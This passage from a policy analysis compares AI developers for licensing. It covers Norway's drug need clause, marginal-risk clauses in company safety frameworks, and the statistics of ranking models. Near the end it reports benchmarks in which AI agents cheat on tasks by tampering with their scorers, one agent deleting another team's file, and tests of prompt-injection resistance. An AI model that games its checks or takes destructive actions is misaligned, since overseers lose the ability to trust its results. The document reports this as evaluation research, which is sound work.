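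*Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause* (Brooks and Geyer, 2016) reports that the authority rejected about 40% of applications between 1981 and 1983, and that the need clause played a part in 60% of those rejections. The clause therefore counted against roughly one application in four. Norway had about 2,200 products on sale, while European countries outside the Nordic region had between 7,000 and 25,000. Not all of that gap was due to the clause, because the other Nordic countries also had short lists and Norway was a small market.

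In *Less Is More*, a study based on the health authorities' archives, Hobæk and Lie (2019) found that officials deliberately left "need" undefined so that they could adapt it. Officials usually allowed only a few brands of the same drug, but accepted eleven brands of penicillin. They were much stricter with cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, because they worried that wider use would breed resistant bacteria. A new cephalosporin had to be clearly better for some patients than any antibiotic already on sale. By 1979 they had rejected at least ten.

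Doctors accepted this partly because they could apply for a special licence to prescribe an unapproved drug. They received 16,000 licences in 1977. These drugs made up 2.4% of national spending on medicines, but as much as 20% in some large hospitals. Norway could manage with a short list because other countries kept the drugs it left out on the market.

The clause had benefits. Norway has had less antibiotic resistance than most countries, and Hobæk and Lie credit the clause with encouraging cautious prescribing. Two drugs that other countries withdrew because of side effects, benoxaprofen and ticrynafen, never reached the Norwegian market. But officials decided in private, without having to treat companies equally, and companies couldn't appeal on the merits. An AI regulator with that much freedom could turn away any developer it disliked.

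Norway let the clause lapse in January 1994 to join the European single market, where regulators could consider only a drug's quality, safety and efficacy. The expected large increase in new products did not happen, although the authority approved more near-copies of existing drugs. Hospitals' lists of preferred drugs and the state's decisions about which drugs to pay for then served much of the clause's purpose.

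### The dispute over added value

Some researchers want European regulators to require added therapeutic value again, meaning that a new drug must be better than existing treatments. Brooks and Geyer cite an estimate that 85% to 90% of new drugs offer little or no clinical advantage. If such drugs couldn't go on sale, companies would have more reason to seek real advances. The industry has long replied that limited lists discourage research. Norway is weak evidence either way, because its market was too small to influence what multinational companies developed. Norway did not wait longer for important drugs, because officials spent less time on the others.

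There are also good medical reasons for having several similar drugs. A patient may tolerate one and not another, and a second supplier helps when the first runs short. Any advantage may become clear only after years of use.

European countries mostly compare drugs when they decide what to pay for them. Since 2011 Germany has linked a new drug's price to how it performs against other treatments. Since January 2025 the EU has run joint assessments that compare new cancer drugs with existing ones, but it still approves drugs on their own merits, much as the US does. AI regulators could also keep approval separate from purchasing. Government departments could buy B's model because it is safer, and publish their reasons, while A's model stayed on sale to everyone else.

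### Whether avoidable risk is unacceptable

The case for substitution starts from the premise that a regulator tolerates some severe failures because people benefit from the model. If B gives the same people the same benefits with a failure rate of 0.9, A's extra 0.7 brings them nothing, and a regulator that renews A's permission accepts that extra harm for no reason. The European Commission adds that risk assessments are uncertain, so a product that passes may be more dangerous than it looks.

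This argument is strong when B gives the same people the same benefits. But it also justifies refusing a product that nobody could call unsafe, which is hard on a company that did everything the regulator asked. The argument applies again whenever a safer product appears, so the regulator would have to refuse B when C reached 0.5, and would end up with one developer. The pesticide rule avoids this by requiring a large difference in risk and enough remaining alternatives, but with those conditions it has hardly ever applied.

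The argument also assumes that B stays as safe as it is now. With A gone, B's rate could rise from 0.9 to the limit of 2.0 and few users would leave, because they would have no better alternative. Once B's rate passed 1.6, the public would be worse off than if the regulator had renewed A's permission. A regulator that refuses A because B's rate is 0.9 should therefore make a maximum rate of 0.9, or close to it, a condition of B's permission.

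### General-purpose models and "the same job"

It is harder to judge whether one general-purpose model can replace another than whether two pesticides control the same insect on the same crop, because a model writes software, translates letters, summarises medical notes and does thousands of other things. A safer model may be better than the existing one at most of these tasks and useless for a few, perhaps because it handles a minority language badly or can't run on a hospital's own computers. Users have also built software around the existing model's behaviour and would have to test it again with the replacement.

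For AI, the most useful part of Article 50 is that it applies to each use separately. If B were much safer than A for advanced biology work, for example, and could replace it there, the regulator could bar A from that work but leave it on the market for other uses. The regulator would need to make far fewer comparisons, and most of A's users wouldn't notice the restriction. This works only if A can reliably block one kind of work, and a determined user may disguise a biology question as something else.

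Moving A's users to B can also reduce severe failures on some requests and increase them on others. B's rate of 0.9 comes from a standard mix of test requests, but A's users may send a different mix. Suppose A has 1.4 severe failures per 1,000 ordinary requests and 3.4 per 1,000 computer security requests, while B has 0.5 and 4.5. If security requests make up 10% of the test, these figures give the published rates of 1.6 for A and 0.9 for B.

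| Security requests as a share of A's users' requests | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.5 |

At 30%, moving A's users to B achieves less than half of the expected improvement, and at 50% it makes things slightly worse. The regulator therefore needs to know how B performs on the requests that A's users make. People who misuse A on purpose will probably keep trying with B, and if B had few such users before, its past record is weak evidence of how well its safeguards will work against them.

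Not all of A's users will move to B, either. If 14% of them went to D, which has a failure rate of 6.0, and the rest went to B, their average failure rate would be just over 1.6, about the same as with A.

### The risks of relying on one model

Pests adapt faster when every farmer uses the same chemical. Similarly, a way around B's misuse filters becomes more valuable to attackers as more people and companies depend on B. With several models in use, an attacker has to find several bypasses, unless the models share a weakness.

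Dependence on one supplier also makes failures more disruptive. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per year of discovering a flaw so serious that it has to take its model offline. If A and B both operate and their flaws are independent, the chance that both have to go offline in the same year is 0.04%. If B operates alone, the chance that everyone loses service is 2%, fifty times as high. An individual user's chance of losing their usual model is 2% in both cases, but with two developers the user can normally switch to the other model. With no second supplier, a regulator may also hesitate to shut B down when it should.

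These concerns weaken as the number of good suppliers grows. If five developers had rates near 0.1 and a sixth had 1.6, refusing the sixth would deprive users of little and remove a comparatively large risk. Frontier AI has few developers, so a regulator will usually be closer to the situation with A and B.

### Applying the rule to A and B

Under a rule like Article 50, the regulator would first decide whether A needed a comparison. To avoid comparing every developer, it might compare only those above 1.5, three quarters of the limit, which would include A at 1.6.

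It would then ask whether B could serve A's users. B would need enough computing capacity for them and would need to do their work about as well, at a price they could afford. Suppose B can take over nearly all of A's work, but not the work of some hospitals that run A on their own machines.

A's rate is about 1.8 times B's. The pesticide rule requires a factor of ten, so B would need a rate of 0.16. Ten may be too demanding for AI, where even a factor of three could prevent serious harm, but B wouldn't meet that either. B would easily pass if the regulator chose 1.5, so the regulator has to fix the number before it sees the results. C can't count as an alternative because Article 50 considers only products that are already authorised.

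Diversity is also a reason to renew A's permission, since refusing would leave B as the only licensed developer. The regulator should therefore renew it. If B proved far safer in one dangerous field, the regulator could bar A from that field and let hospitals that can't use B apply for an exemption like Norway's special licences.

If the regulator had refused A, its users would have needed time to switch. The pesticide rule's three years would be far too long for models that developers replace within months. Six months might be enough for ordinary customers, but hospitals that have to test the replacement might need longer. The regulator can wait that long because A has met the safety standard, and it should require A to keep meeting that standard until the last user has left.

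## Whether weaker rivals justify weaker safeguards

If B's lower failure rate can count against A, A will want D's higher rate to count in its favour. Suppose A's measured rate is 2.8 severe failures per 1,000 test runs, over the limit of 2.0. A could get under the limit with stricter misuse filters, but it asks the regulator to renew its permission without them. A argues that anyone who wants a model with fewer safeguards can already download D's, which has a rate of 6.0.

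This argument relies on marginal risk, so it depends on the baseline against which the regulator compares A's model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe several baselines, including human performance, the models available at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate than total risk. But they object to companies using a competitor's model as the baseline and then weakening their own safeguards.

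A baseline fixed at a past date is safer than one set by competitors' current models, which gets worse whenever a careless company releases something. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, a model enters a higher risk tier if it gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. Equally helpful models that rivals have released since then don't affect the comparison.

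### What the companies' frameworks allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, when assessing marginal risk.

The clearest clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and three conditions then apply:

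- The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). The third condition is weaker than it looks, because in the example A could let its rate rise to 5.9 and still be more protective than D. The clause's limits on OpenAI therefore come almost entirely from the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

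OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Whenever its safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI must announce a change and stay ahead of the rival only when it uses the clause.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework. In September, it was still working on a way to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It doesn't seem to have published a new version yet, so the 2025 clause probably still stands.

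Google DeepMind's clause is narrower and covers only protecting models from theft. The company may lower the security level for a model whose capabilities aren't "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". It kept this clause in September 2025 when it removed a line from February saying that it might adopt its own protocols only if others did.

Meta's February 2025 framework defines danger by comparison with other models. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release models that could each help a terrorist make the same weapon. Neither model is critical, because the attack could still happen if one of them were withheld, although it couldn't happen if both were. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who gets cancer after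 working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner can say that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

Microsoft and Amazon made vaguer comparisons, with the help available from existing tools. Microsoft's tools explicitly include models that anyone can download.

### Anthropic's escape clause and the 2026 rewrite

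Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, was the model for many of the other frameworks. Its original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have used it only after consulting governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to act.

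This clause was in a footnote, while the main text gave a much firmer impression. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Many readers understood that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. This was reasonable, because the 2023 version stated that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in that situation (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

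On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied commitment to pause. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned of such a change if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to get a different impression.

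The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons are in the first group. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights is now only in the second. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did, but now starts from a lower level and will raise them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

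Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out three scenarios. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or loses its lead.
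- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt something similar at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay.

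In all three scenarios, rivals' conduct can raise the effort Anthropic commits to, but none permits it to remove a safeguard because a rival has fewer. The scenarios don't cover A's situation, in which a developer has no clear lead and one of its rivals is careless. The second commitment applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so it does not apply if even one of them is careless, as D is.

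If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal contribution is low, its main constraint is that it must explain this in a published risk report. The report has to cover what Anthropic knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. A regulator that allowed such arguments at all should copy the disclosure requirement, because it makes them public and somewhat embarrassing.

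### Reactions to the rewrite

Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding transparency. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

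They were less troubled than other critics by the loss of the pause commitment, because the footnote had always made it conditional and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an open admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcomed the new risk reports and the commitment to match better safeguards, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

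This is a fair judgment of a voluntary policy, but it is less useful as a guide for regulators. Because they can enforce the requirement, they don't have to choose between a promise that a company will break and an admission that it won't make one.

### The case for taking weaker rivals into account

A safeguard prevents harm only if the person it stops can't easily get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can download D's model, and it can explain how to make a weapon as well as A's can, A's filter mostly sends the attacker to D. The filter also blocks some legitimate work, such as a biologist's question about a virus, and takes staff and computing power that A could use for other safety work. In its framework, Google DeepMind similarly says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitively reasonable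 but reject most of what companies infer from it.

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. The race models described earlier, in which teams take less care to finish first, give this argument some support.

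But a developer probably keeps more influence than the argument implies. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can draw others towards safer practices by attracting staff and customers who value them. In a footnote he accepts that this still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason for Anthropic to stop racing for first place. He also thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, so setting an example does little to make up for speeding up the race.

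Events in 2026 also count against the idea that one company can't slow down alone. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's safety standards. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free under its policy to pause whenever it saw fit. These examples are only modest evidence, because the pauses have been short so far and each company could see that its main rival was slowing down too.

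The argument from influence is a poor one to make to a regulator, because every applicant can claim to be the responsible company that must stay in the market. Among licensees, a common limit also removes most of the disadvantage of being careful alone. Anthropic accepts the general point in its policy, which describes third-party oversight of all relevant developers as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Only D is not bound by the limit, so the regulator needs to ask how much harm D's existence makes unavoidable.

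Another argument for flexibility is that a company has a reason not to notice that its model has crossed a capability threshold if crossing it immediately triggers a costly pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its justifications for the rewrite. At a renewal, the regulator can deal with this incentive by running the capability tests itself or choosing who runs them.

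### What a developer would have to establish

Williams and colleagues break the claim that weaker safeguards add no meaningful risk into three steps.

The developer must first show that the rival's model has crossed the same capability threshold. This is hard even for a developer's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model required them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on the rival's announcements, which may exaggerate what the model can do. If D's model is too weak to help with a weapon, its lack of safeguards does not justify weaker safeguards for A's model.

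Next, the developer must show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. This is difficult because companies keep some safeguards secret, and different methods can give the same protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies don't seem to have rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, and that commercial pressure will encourage them to judge their own more favorably than their rivals'.

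Finally, the developer must show that total risk wouldn't rise meaningfully if it weakened its own safeguards. It would need to say how large an increase is meaningful, and which safeguards it could weaken, and by how much, before reaching that point. The companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would carry out any of the three steps.

The first two steps are easier when the rival's model is free to download, because the regulator can then test it directly. A therefore has a stronger case when it cites D than it would if it cited a licensed competitor whose safeguards run on the competitor's own computers. The third step is no easier, and its result differs for each kind of harm.

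### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which total risk would stay the same:

- **Awareness:** attackers know that the less protected model exists and can help them.
- **Low switching costs:** they can move to it easily.
- **No complementarities:** they gain nothing by using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Many attackers will use the best-known model, and someone who can type a question into A's website may not be able to run D's model on a suitable computer. An attacker who can use both might give D the steps A would refuse and A the harder steps that look innocent on their own.

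A small example shows how much it matters whether attackers know about a weaker rival and switch to it. Suppose 100 people are trying to misuse a model. Seventy use D, where 60% succeed, and the other 30 know only A, whose filters let 10% succeed. D accounts for 42 successes and A for 3, a total of 45. If A weakens its filters so that half of its 30 attackers succeed, the total rises to 57, an increase of 27%. A could still truthfully say that D was available throughout and that most attackers preferred it.

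A's argument is weaker for accidents, because the victims aren't looking for the most dangerous model. Someone who gets harmful medical advice from A, or whose delusion A encourages, was using A for ordinary reasons. If A weakens its safeguards against these harms, more of its users will be harmed, however many people D has already harmed. The same is true of software that does damage while carrying out a legitimate instruction.

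The risk of losing control of a model also accumulates across developers, as in the earlier example of a ceiling on total risk. Williams and colleagues add that a second escaped model could more than double the harm if the two helped each other or exchanged code. The risk D's developer is taking doesn't justify A taking it too, and is arguably a reason for A to be more careful.

### How standards erode

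Even if every company made these assessments perfectly, Williams and colleagues argue, the practice could still in effect lower standards across the industry to those of the least responsible company. This could happen suddenly, because one careless release gives every other developer the same excuse at once, and each may conclude that its own safeguards no longer achieve much. If they all then weaken their safeguards, even attackers who had never heard of the first model will get help from whichever model they use.

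Total risk could also rise gradually, through a series of small increases. If companies treat a 5% rise in total risk as too small to matter, ten such rises in a row increase it by 63%. Each company can defend its decision by comparing it with the situation just before. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this problem, which it calls "risk creep".

A regulator is better placed than any company to stop safeguards from weakening gradually, because it sees every company's decisions. To do so, it would have to compare each request with conditions on a fixed starting date rather than with the current market. It can't stop safeguards from weakening suddenly if its own rules guarantee every licensee the same concession.

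### Existing rules that compare products

When regulators in other fields compare new products with existing ones, they usually do so to keep standards up. The French railway principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), which has become prominent in European transport regulation, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The test can become stricter as other systems improve, but it isn't relaxed because one railway is unusually dangerous. As Williams and colleagues remark, it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

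The principle would not help A, because A's 2.8 is worse than both natural comparisons, B's 0.9 and A's own earlier 1.6. A passes only if D counts as the state of the art, which would be strange because D is the most dangerous model on the market.

Research on viruses is a better precedent for A. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas a laboratory that works with a new virus creates a risk that didn't exist before. But this research is strictly regulated, so the existing laboratories also have to be safe.

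The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, contains two comparisons. The first lets a company do less assessment and reporting on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The company has to know a good deal about the reference model, so it will usually choose one of its own. OpenAI, for instance, considers every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and treats an update as unnecessary if the model qualifies under this rule. The rule does not allow a company to exceed the acceptable level of risk.

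Commitment 6 of the code lets a company consider freely downloadable models when deciding how well to protect its own model's weights from theft. The marginal argument is strongest here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a more capable one is free. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may reason the same way about misuse filters and other safety measures.

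OpenAI's documents suggest that binding law leaves less room for the argument. The clause about rivals appears in its voluntary framework but not in the one it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. Under the latter, the company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level, though OpenAI still largely decides what level is acceptable.

### A at 2.8 and D at 6.0

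For A's renewal to add no risk, enough of its users would have to move to D if the regulator refused. Suppose a share *d* would go to D and everyone else would go to B. Their average failure rate would be

6.0*d* + 0.9(1 − *d*) = 0.9 + 5.1*d*.

This reaches 2.8 when *d* is about 37%. If the users who didn't choose D stopped using AI models altogether, the share would have to be 47%.

Refusal is the wrong comparison, though, if A could install the stricter filters and get down to 2.0. Renewal at 2.8 then adds 0.8 failures per 1,000 runs unless the filters drive users away. If a share *x* left for D because of them, the average would be

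2.0(1 − *x*) + 6.0*x* = 2.0 + 4*x*,

which reaches 2.8 when *x* is 20%. If half of those who left went to B instead, 55% of A's users would have to leave.

| What the regulator does | Where A's other users go | Share of users who must move to D |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses renewal | To B | 37% |
| Refuses renewal | They stop using AI models | 47% |
| Requires a rate of 2.0 | They stay with A | 20% |

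A would need evidence for any of these figures, such as what its customers did the last time it tightened its filters. Its own prediction isn't enough, because A benefits from predicting a high figure.

Two more conditions would have to hold for the whole term. First, D's rate would have to stay high. If half of A's users would move to D after a refusal, renewing A at 2.8 adds risk once D's rate falls below 4.7. Second, the other licensees would have to not let their rates rise in response to the concession. If the same half would otherwise move to D, renewal prevents 0.65 failures per 1,000 runs among A's users. But if B has as many users as A and lets its rate rise from 0.9 to 1.55, B's added failures cancel that reduction, even though B is still well within the limit of 2.0.

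Severe failures aren't interchangeable, although the reasoning above treats them that way. The risks of losing control of different developers' models add up, so no number of users moving to D would justify weaker safeguards against an escape by A's model. A should have to meet the limit for loss of control whatever D does.

The regulator should therefore not accept D's rate as a reason to renew A's permission at 2.8. If A can reach 2.0 within a few months, the regulator could let it operate until then under a temporary permission that requires it to start installing the filters at once. The regulator should consider D when deciding how A's customers are served during those months, because a sudden shutdown might send some of them to D. D's existence could also justify lighter protection against theft for any older A model that is less capable than D's. A's newer models would need full protection,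 because a thief couldn't get an equivalent as a free download.

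## Measuring developers against one another

Every comparative rule depends on the regulator knowing how safe each developer is. The example file gives rates of 1.6 severe failures per 1,000 test runs for A and 0.9 for B, but a real regulator would have to measure them. Supporters of comparison can argue that this is easier than measuring absolute risk, because anyone can give two models the same test and see which does better, even though nobody knows how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

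### Why comparing seems easier

Suppose the yearly harm from people misusing a model is

attempts × share that succeed × average harm per success.

A regulator can estimate the middle term by testing, but it knows little about the other two. If they are the same for A and B, they cancel out when the regulator divides one developer's harm by the other's. A then causes about 1.8 times as much harm as B (1.6 ÷ 0.9), even if the regulator can't tell how much harm either one causes. Some testing errors also cancel out. If a grader misses a third of each developer's failures, both rates fall by a third and the ratio stays the same.

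But the other two terms probably differ. Developer A may attract more attackers because it is better known, and a more capable model may do more damage each time its safeguards fail. To correct the ratio, the regulator would need the estimates it had hoped to avoid. Even a correct ratio would not show whether either developer is safe enough to operate.

### Three published comparisons

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from what the companies had published, and sent out a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators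 within a domain. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The experts graded against absolute standards, so the grades show that the best company did only moderately well.

The index measures disclosure more than safety. The Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims, and that it is hard to tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing what it does. The index leaves out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. One indicator is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. That makes sense in an index meant to encourage openness, but a regulator could require companies to answer.

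SaferAI, another nonprofit, scored only documents in the study of twelve safety frameworks mentioned earlier, so a company earned points for making a commitment whether or not it kept it. The researchers chose the weights for the study's 65 criteria themselves. In the version titled *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic scored highest at 34% (35% in the version mentioned earlier), Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

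Besides ranking the companies, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company achieved on each criterion and found that a company matching all of them would score 54%, three times the median. This is the most useful result for a regulator because it is evidence of what developers could feasibly commit to, and the regulator can use it without deciding which company is safest.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2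 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

| Comparison | What it measures | Who chose the weights | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Mostly disclosures, with some test results | Seven experts within domains; all domains count equally | Anthropic | Mistral |
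| Stelling and colleagues | Written commitments | The researchers | Anthropic | Cohere |
| Gray Swan, cheating test | Agents' behaviour | Gray Swan; all scenarios count equally | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) |

### Where the rankings agree

The rankings mostly agree where the gaps between developers are large. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in the index and the top seven in the cheating test, and xAI did badly in both. The agreement between the index and the framework study is less informative because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in the index's frameworks domain, although the Institute's experts did the grading.

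The order of the leading developers depends on the test. Anthropic is ahead on documents and OpenAI on cheating. Google's models did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that a set of 15 attacks compromised Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time.

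Two tests of cheating can rank developers differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tasks, though the monitor may have missed some. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, the reverse of Gray Swan's ranking. The institute tested older models on different tasks, so both results could be right, but a regulator would have to decide which tasks mattered.

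Differences between one company's models can also be larger than differences between companies. Google would be far ahead of xAI if a regulator judged it by Gemini 4 Neon, but behind if the regulator used Gemini 3.8 Flash. A regulator that licenses developers has to choose whether to judge each one by its newest model, its worst model or some average.

### How weights reverse a ranking

xAI is seventh in the AI Safety Index. If only the risk assessment and safety frameworks domains counted, it would be fifth, ahead of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If only current harms counted, Meta would fall from fourth place to below Z.ai and Alibaba. A regulator could defend either choice.

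The same can happen with test results. Suppose A's 1.6 failures consist of 0.4 involving weapons and 1.2 involving computer break-ins, while B's 0.9 consist of 0.6 and 0.3. If one weapons failure counts as much as *w* break-ins, the scores are

A: 0.4*w* + 1.2

B: 0.6*w* + 0.3.

B is safer if *w* is below 4.5, and A is safer if it is above. Reasonable people could put *w* at 2 or at 20. A regulator that sets *w* after seeing the results in effect chooses the winner, so regulators should publish the weights before anyone runs the tests.

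### How many test runs a comparison takes

With the weights settled, the regulator still has to rule out luck. The standard formula for the number of runs per developer is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)²,

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the true failure rates, here 0.0016 and 0.0009. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of finding a difference between developers that are equally safe. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of finding the difference when it is real. The square brackets contain the variation due to luck. The answer is about 40,000 runs for each developer.

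In 40,000 runs, A should have about 64 failures and B about 36. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root, and the gap between these two varies by about √(64 + 36) = 10. To keep false alarms to 5%, the regulator has to disregard any gap below 1.96 × 10, or 19.6. The expected gap is 28, which is 8.4 above that threshold, but the observed gap will still fall below it by chance about one time in five.

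With 10,000 runs each, the expected counts are 16 and 9. The regulator would then detect the difference only 29% of the time, and B would look no better than A about one time in ten.

The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between two developers, so separating close rivals takes a great many. Telling 1.6 from 1.9 takes about 300,000 runs per developer. Comparing many developers also creates more chances for error. Five developers make ten pairs, and if all five were equally safe, the regulator would have about a 29% chance of finding at least one false difference unless it used a stricter threshold.

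Applying a fixed limit doesn't necessarily take fewer runs than ranking. With the same power and a 5% chance of passing a developer that is exactly at the limit, the regulator needs about 8,000 runs to show that B's 0.9 is below 2.0, but about 72,000 to show that A's 1.6 is. The number of runs depends on how far the developer is from whatever the regulator compares it with, so ranking has no general statistical advantage or disadvantage.

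These figures assume that each run provides independent evidence, but repeating one scenario a thousand times mostly shows how a model handles that scenario. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios therefore leave a lot of uncertainty. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate is 4.1%. That range is easily narrow enough to distinguish it from Grok 4.7, but probably not from Gemini 4 Neon.

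A regulator can use fewer runs if it makes the test harder. If A failed 16% of the time and B 9%, about 350 runs each would suffice. But a model's behaviour on a harder test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. It also reports that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Developers' failure rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same test in the same environment.

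### Training to the test and recognising it

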